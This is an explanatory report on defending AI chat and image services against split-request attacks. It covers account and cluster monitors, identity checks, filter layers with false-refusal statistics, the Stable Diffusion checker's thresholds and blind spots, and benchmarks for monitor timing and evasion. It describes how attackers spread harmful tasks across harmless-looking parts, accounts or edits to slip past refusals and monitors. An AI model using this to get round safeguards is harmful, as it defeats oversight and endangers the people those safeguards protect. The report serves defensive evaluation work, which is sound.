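Brown and colleagues found that a monitor can catch attacks spread over several accounts, but Sun and colleagues proved that under some conditions it can't do so without refusing many harmless users. The results differ mainly because the two groups compared attacks with different kinds of harmless use. Brown and colleagues compared parts of cyberattacks with general coding and web work, so a part could stand out by its subject or by a slightly higher suspicion score. Sun and colleagues compared each part with harmless requests for exactly the same thing and assumed that nothing else revealed the attacker.

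Brown and colleagues counted an attack as caught after one refusal, whereas Sun and colleagues counted it as successful if the attacker eventually obtained every part. Brown and colleagues' false-positive rate of 1.47% on general conversations would probably exceed Sun and colleagues' 0.5% limit on unrelated requests, though the first rate is per conversation and the second is per request.

Real attacks can resemble either case. The spying operation Anthropic found in 2025 sent thousands of requests and worked against particular targets, so its parts had a lot in common. A patient person who needs three everyday questions answered, like requests A, B and C in the earlier example, is much closer to Sun and colleagues' assumptions. An operator can test which case applies by collecting real harmless requests for the parts it worries about and checking how many of them its monitor refuses.

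### Checking identity

Sun and colleagues' proof covers monitors that work only from the record of requests, so a service can escape the limit by obtaining other evidence or by restricting what people can do. The most direct way is to verify identity. If each person can have only one account, the three questions about record 212 appear in the same history, where a monitor that covers the whole account can connect them. Verification doesn't stop several people from pooling their answers, or one person from using someone else's documents.

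Anthropic already verifies the identity of some users. According to its *Identity verification on Claude*, it asks for a physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, which an outside company, Persona, processes. Anthropic does not accept student cards, digital driving licences or temporary paper documents. It says it is introducing verification for "a few use cases", including access to certain capabilities and routine account checks.

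SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that the information can include a template of the user's facial geometry. In June, a spokesperson described the checks as a way for a small group of flagged users to appeal instead of losing their accounts. Users have criticised Persona's rules on how long it keeps data. People can't change their faces after a leak as they could a password, so this is a serious thing to ask of someone who may have been flagged by mistake.

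Anthropic promises to use the identity data it collects only to confirm who users are. It is unclear whether that would allow it to link two accounts verified with the same passport. Without such a link, identity checks make extra accounts harder to open but do little else to stop someone from splitting a request across accounts.

Identity checks can also exclude people for reasons unrelated to their requests. In October, Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026) reported complaints from people who lost access after verifying their identity with Russian documents. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) added that one was a paying subscriber in New Zealand. Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason.

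### Raising the cost and limiting access

A service can instead charge for new accounts. If an account costs $5, an attacker who uses a new one for each of seven parts pays $35, which will deter almost nobody. Making sixteen attempts at each part, with a new account every time, would cost $560, and running 24,000 accounts would cost $120,000. Account fees therefore work better against mass abuse and repeated attempts than against a split request that succeeds the first time. They also burden students and people in poorer countries more than well-funded attackers.

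Rate limits have much the same strengths and weaknesses. No usable limit would stop an account from sending a single question. A limit on how often people can try again after a refusal would be more useful, because repeated attempts destroy the protection in the favourable case. A provider could apply it only to the few capabilities it is worried about, so most users would never notice. But the provider would need some way to recognise the same person on a new account, or the count would restart.

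Scoped permissions avoid much of the problem by giving people only the access their work requires. The salary chatbot could let payroll staff look up individual records and give everyone else only averages for large groups. It would not need to identify who was combining answers about record 212, because only payroll staff could get those answers. This suits companies, which already know their employees and their jobs. A clerk with permission could still misuse it, but the company would know whose account to investigate.

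A company that runs a public chatbot has no staff list to check users against, so it has to decide whom to trust. Anthropic now checks educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups more strictly because people setting up fraudulent accounts exploited those routes most. Many users with legitimate reasons to ask sensitive questions use the same routes. Independent researchers may find it hardest to get access because they have no employer to vouch for them.

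A provider can also require agents to run their code inside its restricted environment, where it can see some of the parts being combined and can block the final action. This gives no protection when a user copies the answers and combines them elsewhere.

Monitoring across accounts reduces privacy even without identity checks. Brown and colleagues' second judge reads conversations from several people to decide about one of them. The service could therefore refuse someone because strangers asked similar questions, and it could hardly explain why without revealing what those strangers wrote. Sharing evidence between companies, as Anthropic says it does for distillation campaigns, could catch attackers who use several services, but it would also spread the effects of a mistaken flag to other services.

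Sun and colleagues list privacy-preserving credentials as one possible remedy. These could let people prove that they hold only one account without giving the AI company a passport or photograph. The researchers didn't test any, and someone would still have to check each person's identity before issuing one.

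## Filtering generated images and images built up in steps

People who split a question usually combine the answers in private, where no filter can check the result. An image service can often check the combined result, because it makes the finished picture itself. If a user edits a picture in ten harmless-looking steps, the tenth picture contains the effects of all ten, and the service can check it before showing it to the user. This helps only if the check is good and the harm is visible in the picture.

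### The layers of an image service

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes three layers of safeguards for the image generator that the company added to ChatGPT in March 2025. The chat model that reads the user's message can decline to call the generator. If it calls the generator, text and image classifiers check the prompt and can stop the generator before it produces an image. More classifiers and a reasoning model trained on OpenAI's content policies then check the finished image and can block it before the user sees it.

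The service also compares each uploaded picture with known images of child sexual abuse, using a tool from the child-safety organisation Thorn. After a confirmed match, OpenAI rejects the upload, reports it and bans the account. A yes-or-no rule suits this check because a picture either matches a known one or doesn't. Finding uncatalogued abuse images requires a classifier, which can be wrong.

At launch the service refused to edit realistic pictures of children, so another classifier checks uploads for them. OpenAI tuned it to answer "child" in doubtful cases. In a test on nearly 4,000 pictures, it recognised 97% of the 1,113 realistic pictures of children, and 80% of its "child" labels were correct. It must therefore have labelled about 1,350 pictures "child", about 270 of them wrongly, or roughly 9% of the pictures that were not realistic pictures of children. Because of such errors, some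 young-looking adults could not edit their own photos. This inconvenience is small compared with the harm of missing a child, so a low threshold makes sense.

### How many harmless requests the layers stop

The addendum is unusual in giving figures for wrongful refusals as well as for unsafe pictures. OpenAI tested the filters with and without the chat model's own refusals:

| Source of the test requests | Layers in use | Unsafe pictures | Wrongful refusals |
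|---|---|---|---|
| Human testers | Filters only | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| Human testers | Filters and chat model | 2.9% | 14.4% |
| Automated testing | Filters only | 3.1% | 10.1% |
| Automated testing | Filters and chat model | 2.5% | 17.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | Filters only | 7.1% | 0.4% |
| Real-world scenarios | Filters and chat model | 6.8% | 0.7% |

With the human testers' requests, the chat model's refusals lowered the rate of unsafe pictures by 1.6 percentage points but raised the rate of wrongful refusals by 8.5 points. For violent, abusive or hateful pictures, unsafe results fell from 8.6% to 4.8%, while wrongful refusals rose from 8.3% to 20.5%. On this evidence, the chat model was a rather imprecise filter. It had to judge the request from the conversation, while the last layer could look at the picture.

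The system might refuse harmless requests more often than the rate in the table suggests. OpenAI counts a refusal as wrongful if its policies allow the request, but the rate may be a share of all test conversations. If half of those conversations contained harmful requests, the rate among harmless ones would be twice as high.

The real-world scenarios produced far fewer wrongful refusals, probably because most people's requests are nowhere near the limits of the policy. But even a low rate affects many people. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), users create 4 billion images a week with the company's tools. If filters wrongly blocked another 0.4% of that number, they would block 16 million images a week.

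OpenAI's system cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026) and 2.5 (September 2026) do not give a rate of wrongful refusals. *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, shows why developers would want one. The developer who wrote it requested six images through the API with moderation set to "low" and received only an error, though ChatGPT always accepted such requests. The developer could not tell whether the model had drawn something forbidden or the filter was too strict.

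Missing error rates are an old problem in this field. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, write that platforms have relied on fewer than a handful of opaque classifiers to find new images of child abuse. They welcome OpenAI's decision in November to publish evaluation details for such a classifier.

### What the prompt filter and the image filter each catch

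OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 reports how the layers performed on the same pictures. OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, had an AI grader judge each result ten times, and measured how many of the forbidden pictures each filter would have caught. It tested the standard mode and a "thinking" mode, in which the system reasons and uses tools before it draws.

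| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the policy | 685 | 464 |
| Share of those caught by the prompt filter | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Share of those caught by the image filter | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Share of those caught by at least one filter | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Forbidden pictures missed by both | 27 | 58 |

The image filter did better in both modes, especially in thinking mode. The prompt filter is still worth keeping because it makes different mistakes. If the two filters' misses were independent, about 20 pictures would get past both filters in standard mode and 56 in thinking mode, and the actual numbers are only slightly higher.

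Thinking mode produced far fewer forbidden pictures per prompt because its model learned to turn a forbidden request into an acceptable picture, much as in the safe-completion training described earlier. The forbidden pictures that remained were evidently harder to recognise, so the two effects nearly cancel out. Users would have seen a forbidden picture in about 0.9% of cases in standard mode and 0.8% in thinking mode, which OpenAI reports as 99.1% and 99.2% safe output. In standard mode, though, 78% of the pictures broke no rule before filtering, so a service with no filter would have scored 78%.

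OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) gives results for each type of harm. The new model comes in two versions, Sunburst and Flare. On prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, Sunburst would have shown one 1.09% of the time, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0, a difference that is not statistically significant. These are three of the categories for Sunburst:

| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Forbidden picture shown |
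|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% |
| Help with wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |

If every blocked request would have led to a forbidden picture, the filters caught more than 99% of the forbidden sexual pictures but only about 78% of those that help with wrongdoing. The samples are small, and the percentages are consistent with one miss in 193 prompts for sexual content and 7 in 245 for wrongdoing. Still, the difference is in the expected direction, because nudity is visible, while a diagram's danger depends on what it explains and how someone uses it.

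### A worked example: the Stable Diffusion safety checker

Commercial services don't publish their filters' thresholds, so the best-documented example is the checker that came with Stable Diffusion, an image model that Stability AI released to the public in August 2022. The checker's code was public but undocumented, and Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out what it does.

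The checker reads only the finished picture. It uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match pictures with captions, to turn the picture into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. CLIP can turn words into a list of the same length, so the checker can compare a picture with a concept by calculating their *cosine similarity*:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists, a · b is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and |a| and |b| are their lengths as vectors. The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Even a good caption rarely has a CLIP similarity near 1, so the checker's thresholds look low.

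The checker has a list of 17 forbidden concepts, each with its own threshold. Rounded to two decimal places, the threshold is 0.18 for "sexual", 0.19 for "nsfw" (not safe for work) and eight other concepts, and between 0.20 and 0.22 for the rest. If a picture's similarity to any concept is above that concept's threshold, the checker replaces the picture with a black one.

Three further "special care" concepts describe children, with thresholds from 0.19 to 0.22. Matching one of these doesn't block a picture. It lowers all 17 of the other thresholds by 0.01. (In the paper's pseudocode this condition is the wrong way round, but the main text describes it correctly.) The table shows two invented, harmless pictures that are equally similar to "nsfw", and whose similarity to every other forbidden concept is too low to matter:

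| | Adults at a swimming pool | A family at a swimming pool |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to "young child" (threshold 0.22) | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Reduction in the other thresholds | 0 | 0.01 |
| Similarity to "nsfw" | 0.185 | 0.185 |
| Threshold for "nsfw" after the reduction | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Result | shown | replaced with a black picture |

The family picture fails only because of the reduction. This is a simple way to score a combination of concepts, because neither similarity would have blocked the picture by itself. It is the only combination the checker scores. The checker never adds the 17 similarities together, so a picture that scores 0.16 for all of them passes, even if it also matches a special-care concept. Matching two special-care concepts has no more effect than matching one.

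A stricter threshold can't help with harms that aren't on the list. All 17 concepts are sexual, and Rando and colleagues found that the checker let violent pictures through, including some of children. It also blocked some harmless pictures. When they asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the checker blocked 8 of 15 results. It blocked none when they replaced the name with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman".

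A single embedding represents everything in the picture, so a forbidden detail affects it less when the picture contains a lot of other things. Rando and colleagues suggest cutting the picture into regions and checking each one, retraining CLIP to give explicit content more weight, or adding a filter on the text prompt, which OpenAI's DALL·E already had. A filter that checks regions also needs to check the whole picture, because each region could be harmless when the whole picture isn't.

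The developers had published only the embeddings of the 17 concepts, to spare users the explicit words. The researchers recovered 15 of the concepts exactly by comparing the embeddings with those of words from public lists. Hiding the list therefore gave little protection, but made it harder for developers to notice that violence was missing from it.

### Edits that add up

Suppose the company with the salary chatbot also gives its staff an image tool, and its policy forbids pictures that ridicule a colleague. A user uploads a photo from the office party and asks for three edits. The scores are invented, and the filter blocks anything that scores 0.5 or more:

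| Instruction | Score for the instruction | Score for the resulting picture |
|---|---|---|
| Move this person to a circus tent | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Add an orange wig | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Add white face paint and a red nose | 0.05 | 0.70 |

The instructions are harmless and their scores total only 0.12, so a filter that adds up the scores wouldn't block them. The last picture shows a colleague as a clown, and an output filter can block it without any information about the earlier steps.

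*Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) describes earlier attacks on image models that produce forbidden pictures through harmless-looking steps. The user either edits a picture gradually or spreads the pieces of a forbidden prompt over a conversation. In both cases, the service ends up generating a single unsafe picture, so a good output filter has a chance to stop it.

A picture also preserves the results of earlier edits. Starting a new conversation with a chatbot clears the history that a monitor relies on, but a user who saves the half-finished clown and uploads it to a new conversation, or from a new account, brings those results along. A stateless filter that checks pictures can therefore catch some split requests that would take a stateful monitor to catch in text. Linking accounts, which is very difficult for questions and answers, matters much less here.

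However, the user still has the previous picture when the service blocks the last one. It already shows a colleague in a circus tent with an orange wig, and the user can add a red nose in any paint program. The last step is sometimes the easiest, and blocking it then prevents very little.

DecomposedHarm, the dataset used to test the sequential monitor described earlier, includes text-to-image tasks. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* reports success rates for attacks and for the monitor, but these also cover questions and agent tasks, so they are weak evidence about images in particular. Unlike an output filter, the monitor judges the growing list of prompts. It could stop the clown before the generator draws it, perhaps one step earlier than an output filter would, but only if the instructions make clear what the edits will produce.

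### How far the advantage over text goes

A text filter often has no finished product comparable to an image to check. When one service makes the picture, OpenAI's results suggest that the image filter catches most of the forbidden content the model draws, and more than the prompt filter does. Those tests used prompts that asked for forbidden content, so they don't measure split requests directly. Splitting a request should weaken the prompt filter more than the image filter, because each prompt looks more innocent but the finished picture is much the same.

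This advantage depends on the service assembling the final result, which is more likely with pictures than with text. If a user asks a chatbot to combine its earlier answers into one document, an output filter can check the whole document. Users seldom need to ask, because they can read several answers together without special tools. Combining pictures convincingly takes some software and skill, so more people will let the service do it. But anyone with an image editor can paste a face from one picture onto a body from another, and the service's filters will have checked only the two harmless pictures. An attacker can also make the last edit with a downloadable model such as Stable Diffusion, after removing the code that checks its images.

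An image model can draw a diagram that contains written instructions, and a user can ask for the diagram in parts. A filter that checks one picture at a time will miss instructions spread over five of them, just as a text filter would miss instructions spread over five messages. OpenAI asked a bioweapons expert to examine pictures from Images 2.0 that might help a novice make dangerous substances, and the expert found them accurate enough to do so in limited cases. The company therefore applies a special biology policy to everything that goes into or comes out of the image generator. OpenAI tested Images 2.5's knowledge by having it write its reasoning and answer inside a picture. The model did not reach the company's "high" level for biology or cybersecurity, but OpenAI kept the stricter protections.

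### Harm that isn't in the picture

The clown picture might be a cruel joke, or the colleague might have asked for it for a birthday invitation. The picture could be identical in both cases, so no filter, however accurate, can determine from the picture alone whether the colleague agreed to it. The GPT-4o addendum makes a similar point about bullying, which may be apparent only to the person it targets, and tells people to report abuse through the company's help centre.

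Services deal with this by making rules about things they can observe. When OpenAI refused to edit realistic photos of children, it didn't have to find out whether a parent had agreed. It allowed pictures of adult public figures, who can opt out, although it had tried to prevent all pictures of public figures in its earlier DALL·E models. An opt-out list lets the service check who has objected, but people have to know about the list, and it doesn't help a private person whose colleague has a photo from the office party. The colleague's employer could instead let staff edit only photos of themselves, checking each upload against their staff record photo. This would block the cruel joke, but also the birthday invitation unless the person pictured made it.

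Harm can also come from a combination of pictures. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* studies stories in which each picture appears harmless but the order of the pictures and the relationships between them convey a hateful message. Unlike in the clown example, no single picture contains all the harm, so a filter could classify every prompt and every picture correctly and still let the story through. But the service made the whole story, so it can check all the pictures together if it has kept them.

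### Checking every picture

Most services already check the picture after every edit, because the user sees the result of each one. This protects against a user who stops early and keeps a harmful intermediate picture. It also makes false alarms more likely in long sessions. If a filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless pictures, and its mistakes are independent, about 2% of harmless sessions with 20 edits will have at least one false alarm.

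In practice, the filter's mistakes won't be independent, because successive versions of a picture look alike. Most users would never have a false alarm, while someone whose photo resembles forbidden content might have one after every edit. The average false-alarm rate doesn't show this, so a service should also measure how many sessions its filter makes unusable.

The number of edits is poor evidence of bad intent. OpenAI advertises Images 2.6 partly on the control it gives users over repeated edits, and a designer refining a product photo might easily make 20 changes.

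### Carrying the edit history

After enough edits, the office-party photo might look like a drawing of an anonymous clown. A filter that checks only this drawing can't detect that a real person is involved, but the original upload makes it obvious. A monitor that compares the original, the latest picture and the list of instructions could catch this. It would need to process only two pictures however many edits there were, which takes much less computation than checking every version again.

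Even a history of one step helps, because some edits are harmful only when applied to particular photos. "Make this person look older" is fine for most photos but cruel for some. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) introduces EditSafetyBench, which tests whether editing systems take both the prompt and the picture into account. It pairs safe and unsafe pictures from 11 categories of risk with nine editing prompts that express three types of intent. The four systems tested showed a systematic mismatch between text and pictures. As the title suggests, they responded more strongly to harmful words than to harmful pictures. The paper attributes this to safety methods inherited from systems that handle only text or only pictures.

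The benchmark records whether a system accepts or refuses the request, but doesn't check the resulting picture. A system that accepts a dubious edit and returns a harmless picture would therefore look worse than it is. Nine prompts also can't cover all the ways people ask for edits. But the results support judging the upload and the instruction together, which OpenAI says it does in Images 2.5 to catch malicious edits. The published results don't show how much this helps, because they compare whole models.

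A monitor that reads the full history of instructions might also flag a user for something they have since removed, such as the red nose, even though the output filter would pass the final picture. The service would also have to keep people's photos for longer, and these often show friends or relatives who never gave consent. It could reduce this risk by deleting the original when the session ends, but if the user then uploaded the half-finished picture in a new session, the monitor would not have the earlier history.

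Invisible marks could restore part of that link. OpenAI adds origin metadata and an invisible watermark, Google DeepMind's SynthID, to pictures from Images 2.5. If a service detects its own mark in an upload, the picture has already been through a generator. The mark alone doesn't show what the original looked like, and most marked uploads will come from ordinary users who want to change something.

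### Scoring combinations of concepts

The third design checks for things that are harmless separately but harmful together in one picture, such as a real colleague and a clown costume. The Stable Diffusion checker does this with a fixed rule for one type of combination. Fixed rules take little compute and are easy to inspect, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of concepts. The checker's 20 concepts form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and most would need their own test pictures before anyone could set a sensible threshold.

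The alternative is a model that looks at the image and reasons about a written policy, as OpenAI's output monitor does. It can recognise a combination that nobody listed, but it costs more to run, and its reasons are harder to check than whether a similarity of 0.185 exceeds a threshold of 0.18. A service could use fixed rules for the few combinations it never allows and the model for the rest.

For several pictures, the filter also needs a way to judge their order. OpenAI's video service offers one possible approach. Its safety models check a video's frames, transcripts of its sound and written descriptions of its scenes, according to the *Sora 2 System Card*. A description can bring together what happens in several frames, so a text classifier might recognise a hateful story even if every frame passes. The same method could work for a series of pictures or for the short animations that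 Images 2.6 can make. But it only works if the description includes the detail that matters, and summaries of text conversations have the same weakness.

None of these designs helps if the user makes the harmful edit with another company's tool or a model that has no filter, but altering the photo itself beforehand can give some protection. *TarPro* (Shen, Quan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that makes changes too small for people to see, so that editing models fail when someone tries to turn the photo into sexual or similar content. Earlier methods also disrupted ordinary edits and still let some harmful ones through. TarPro is designed to disrupt only harmful edits, and it outperformed the earlier methods in the researchers' tests. It would not stop the clown picture, and the owner has to treat the photo before publishing it, so copies already online are unprotected.

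## Testing whether a system withstands split requests

A test of split requests compares what an attacker gets by asking for a harmful task all at once with what they get by asking for it in parts. It also has to count the harmless users the system blocks.

### Choose tasks that the system refuses

Each task in the test should be one the system refuses when asked directly, as the salary chatbot refuses to say whose salary is in record 212. Otherwise, nobody needs to split the request. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) found that two Claude models answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a popular multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. When a model will answer such questions directly, splitting them makes the answers worse. Agent benchmarks can have the same problem. Kothamasu and colleagues ran three agents on two earlier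 benchmarks, and the agents refused only 11% to 29% of the harmful tasks in one and 20% to 55% in the other.

The attacker should also need the system's help. On the chemical, biological and cybercrime questions in HarmBench, an older test, most models scored above 80% with a simple jailbreak, including weak ones that anyone can download. An attacker who succeeds on those questions with a strong model has gained little. The 2025 paper therefore measures *uplift*:

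uplift = success rate with the strong model − success rate of the weak model alone

To find suitable questions, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write 4,800 variants of WMDP questions, each more dangerous than the original. They kept a question only if several strong models agreed on the answer, a safety-trained Claude model refused it, and weak models nearly always got it wrong. Fifty biology questions met these criteria, as did some on cybersecurity. The researchers call the method Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses.

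GPT-5 gave the right answer to 1.3% of the biology questions when asked directly, at most 19% after a jailbreak, and 45% to 51% when the attacker split them. The rise from 1% to 51% overstates how much GPT-5 helped, because the attacker's weak model can guess. If each question has four options, guessing gets 25% right, so the uplift is about 20 to 26 percentage points. The result is now mainly of historical interest because newer tests use stronger models and tasks that a model has to carry out.

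### Compare with the best model an attacker could download

DecompBench, a set of 253 agent tasks that Kothamasu and colleagues built at Carnegie Mellon, is one of these newer tests. Each task must be harmful as a whole, take several dependent steps, consist of parts that are harmless alone, and be too hard for a weak model without safeguards to complete in full. The researchers wrote 101 outlines by hand, in eight categories such as financial crime and evidence tampering. Software filled in the outlines from a catalogue of 335 harmless actions, and the researchers checked the finished tasks.

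DecompBench lets developers measure how well their agents resist misuse, but it doesn't prevent that misuse. The university's announcement, *A Browser Extension for Users, a Stress Test for Developers* (Williams, 2026), is therefore inaccurate when it says at one point that DecompBench "prevents malicious actors" from misusing chatbots.

The weak model in the fourth condition was a 2024 model, Llama 3.1 8B, with its refusals removed. It completed none of the tasks, but attackers can now download much better models. One of them, GLM-5.3, completed 53% of the split tasks in the main test, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 and 43% for Claude Opus 5. An attacker who removed GLM-5.3's refusals might not need the commercial models or need to split the tasks. DecompBench didn't test that version, so it shows that splitting gets past refusals but not how much a commercial model adds to what attackers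 already have.

### Check the parts separately and the result as a whole

Testers should send each part to an ordinary filter in a new conversation, from an account with no history. Otherwise, a system may get credit for resisting split requests when it has only recognised one badly disguised part. Sun and colleagues made this check a condition for including a task. Kothamasu and colleagues used three classifiers that had played no role in writing the tasks, and compared a sample of 150 verdicts with a person's, which matched 95% to 99% of the time.

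The evaluator then has to confirm that the parts together complete the task. For record 212, the three answers must leave exactly one person. For agents, Kothamasu and colleagues inspected the databases and files afterwards. About 75% of their checks follow fixed rules, such as testing whether a certain row now exists. The rest rely at least partly on an AI judge, which agreed with a person 91% of the time.

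A task counts as a success only if it passes every check. Claude Opus 5 passed 62% of the checks in the split version but completed 43% of the tasks. Both figures are worth reporting because a half-finished attack can still do damage.

The evaluator should also record why attacks fail. In DecompBench, refusals caused 3% to 32% of the failures on split tasks, depending on the agent. The rest happened because the agent made a mistake, such as using the wrong column name. A better model may not make that mistake, so these failures should not count as protection. Sun and colleagues avoid the problem by also reporting how often the attacker receives every necessary part, whether or not the parts work together.

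### Add harmless users who ask for the same things

For each part, the test needs requests from people with an ordinary reason to make them, such as the payroll clerk. If the attacker's questions are worded differently from the clerk's, a monitor could pass by recognising the wording. Sun and colleagues prevent this by rotating the roles. Suppose the evaluator has ten versions of the question about record 212's office. In each run, the attacker uses a different version and clerks use the other nine, so no wording reliably indicates an attack.

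Including these users also shows when a monitor blocks at random. Suppose a monitor refuses 30% of all questions about salary records, including the clerks' questions. In a test with only attackers, it would seem to protect the records fairly well, because an attacker who needs three answers and gets one attempt at each succeeds only 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Sun and colleagues divide the share of attack requests blocked by the share of matching harmless requests blocked. Here the ratio is 1, which means the monitor is no more likely to block an attack request than a harmless one.

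General traffic is a poor substitute for matched requests when measuring false alarms. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) tests ways to detect groups of accounts that collect a model's answers in order to copy it. One detector raised no false alarms in 960 samples of ordinary traffic drawn from 24 weeks. But when ten accounts ran a harmless evaluation of the model together, the detector flagged them 97% of the time.

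### Set the false-positive budget in advance

The evaluator should decide before the test what share of harmless users the system may stop. Setting separate limits for matched and unrelated requests, as Sun and colleagues did, prevents the huge number of unrelated requests from hiding frequent refusals of people like the clerk.

A test that allows many false positives can make an unusable monitor look good. Pramod and colleagues allowed false positives on up to 10% of harmless transcripts, and most of their monitors had a usable threshold at that limit. With a limit of 2%, five of the six combinations of their three main monitors and two kinds of attack had no usable threshold, because the monitor gave the highest possible score to more than 2% of harmless transcripts.

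Live services need far lower false-alarm rates. Constitutional Classifiers++, for example, flags only 0.05% of traffic. If a monitor raises no false alarms in *n* independent harmless conversations, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its true false-alarm rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 0.05% therefore takes about 6,000 harmless conversations without a false alarm. The 525 harmless transcripts that Pramod and colleagues used for split requests could at best have shown a rate below about 0.6%.

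### Measure when the flag comes

Suppose a system flags 80 of 100 harmful conversations. It flags 20 before anything harmful happens, 35 between the first harmful step and the completion of the task, and 25 after completion. Recall is 80%, but timely detection is only 35%. If the system blocks each conversation as soon as it flags it, it stops 55 attacks, because the 20 early flags also prevent harm. The 25 late flags are useful only for investigating what happened.

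The Oxford benchmark that Pramod and colleagues published in October 2026 tests whether monitors catch split requests. It has 6,219 transcripts of agents at work, including split requests, hostile instructions hidden in tool results, and harmless tasks. The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations and gave credit for a flag only inside a *harm window*, which opens when the agent first commits to a harmful action and closes with the action that completes the goal. In one 72-message transcript, the window runs from message 25 to message 68. For split requests, the median window is ten messages long.

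Monitors that read the whole transcript separated harmful transcripts from harmless ones very well, with an AUROC of about 0.95. Their timing was much worse. These are results for four monitors on split requests, all using the same model, in per cent:

| What the monitor does | Harmless flagged | Too early | In the window | Too late | Never flagged | In the window, best threshold on test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
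| Scores suspicious quotations from the transcript | 8.0 | 52.0 | 37.8 | 1.9 | 8.3 | 49.5 |
| Judges the agent's current message alone | 8.6 | 43.5 | 33.4 | 1.4 | 21.6 | 33.4 |
| Reads everything, judges the latest action | 13.0 | 74.0 | 21.4 | 0.6 | 4.0 | 43.3 |
| Reads everything, judges the purpose of the tasks | 8.0 | 88.8 | 3.8 | 1.1 | 6.3 | 16.6 |

Almost all the badly timed flags were early, unlike those in the invented example. Some missed the window by one message because the last monitor in the table also scores the user's messages and often flagged the request just before the agent acted on it. Counting flags that come one message early raises that monitor's best result from 17% to 39%.

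The researchers also examined 21 early flags from three monitors. Two were on steps that were already harmful, 18 were on preparation, such as drafting a deceptive message, and only one was clearly a mistake. The low figures therefore don't mean that these monitors would let most attacks finish. However, the monitors might also flag harmless users, because many people draft messages and look up public information for good reasons. The benchmark doesn't test this, since its harmless transcripts are ordinary tasks rather than requests for the same preparation.

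The boundaries of the window are uncertain too. An AI model chose the first harmful message in each transcript. When a second model from another company repeated this for 40 transcripts, it chose the same message in 27.

A simpler measure is the number of turns an attacker completes before the first flag, which Brown and colleagues used in their 2026 study of clusters. The result depends on how the evaluator treats missed attacks. Suppose ten attacks last 20 turns each. One monitor catches each attack after 10 turns. Another catches five after 2 turns and misses the rest. If only caught attacks count, the second monitor averages 2 turns and looks far better. If a missed attack counts as 20 turns, as in Brown and colleagues' method, the second monitor averages 11 turns, slightly worse than the first monitor's 10.

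A test that counts turns before detection should also record what the attacker achieved in that time. In the same study, a standard monitor typically caught attacks split within one conversation while the attacker was still gaining access, but attacks split across separate agents could carry out nearly the whole operation before the monitor caught them.

### Let the attacker try again

Testing each part only once overstates how well the system holds up, because real attackers can reword a request or open another account. The evaluator should fix the number of attempts and report the success rate after one, two and perhaps sixteen. A second attempt undid much of the protection from Sun and colleagues' ideal monitor, even in the arrangement that most favoured it. The evaluator should give harmless users the same number of attempts, since they also try again after a refusal.

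A test should let the attacker respond to the system, which a fixed set of transcripts doesn't allow. Pramod and colleagues had a model rewrite transcripts that a monitor had caught, with up to five attempts each. The rewrites stayed harmful and escaped detection in at most 5 of 40 cases. But the model could only change the wording around actions the agent had already taken. The researchers contrast this with SLEIGHT-Bench, in which the attacking agent chooses its own actions. On that benchmark, a monitor using Claude Opus 4.6 missed 20 of the 40 attacks in all ten trials, with false positives held to 1%. An evaluator who has only fixed transcripts should treat the results as an upper limit on how well the system would do against a determined attacker.

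### Say what the system adds up over

A report should state whether the system combines evidence within a message, a conversation, an account or a cluster of accounts, and how long it keeps that evidence. The main tests differ in this respect, so their scores aren't comparable:

| Test | What the monitors combine | Harmless cases |
|---|---|---|
| Pramod and colleagues | Messages in one conversation | Ordinary multi-step tasks, and tasks the agent refuses partway |
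| Brown and colleagues, 2025 | Requests from one account | Parts of questions that models answer freely |
| Brown and colleagues, 2026 | Similar requests from many accounts | General coding and web tasks |
| Sun and colleagues | Varies, up to all requests to the service | Requests for the same parts, and unrelated ones |
| Kothamasu and colleagues | Nothing, because the test has no outside monitor | None |

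The best approach is to send the same tasks in three ways: within one conversation, across several conversations from one account, and across several accounts. A drop in recall between two of these shows where the system fails to connect the parts of a request.

The evaluator should also vary how many harmless requests surround the attack. The account-level monitor in the 2025 paper keeps up to 30 of a user's most suspicious requests and has a language model read them together. With Llama 3 70B as the reader, this raised the AUROC from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86. On constructed user histories of 10 to 400 requests, the monitor made more mistakes as the share of harmful requests fell. Testing only users who send mostly harmful requests would have missed this weakness.

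### Results that mislead

Test data can contain accidental clues to which conversations are attacks. In one earlier example, attacks were longer than harmless conversations, and in another, harmless conversations contained more famous names. A quick check is to try to separate the two groups using only features such as length, opening words or number of names. If that works, a good score is weak evidence that the monitor can detect split requests.

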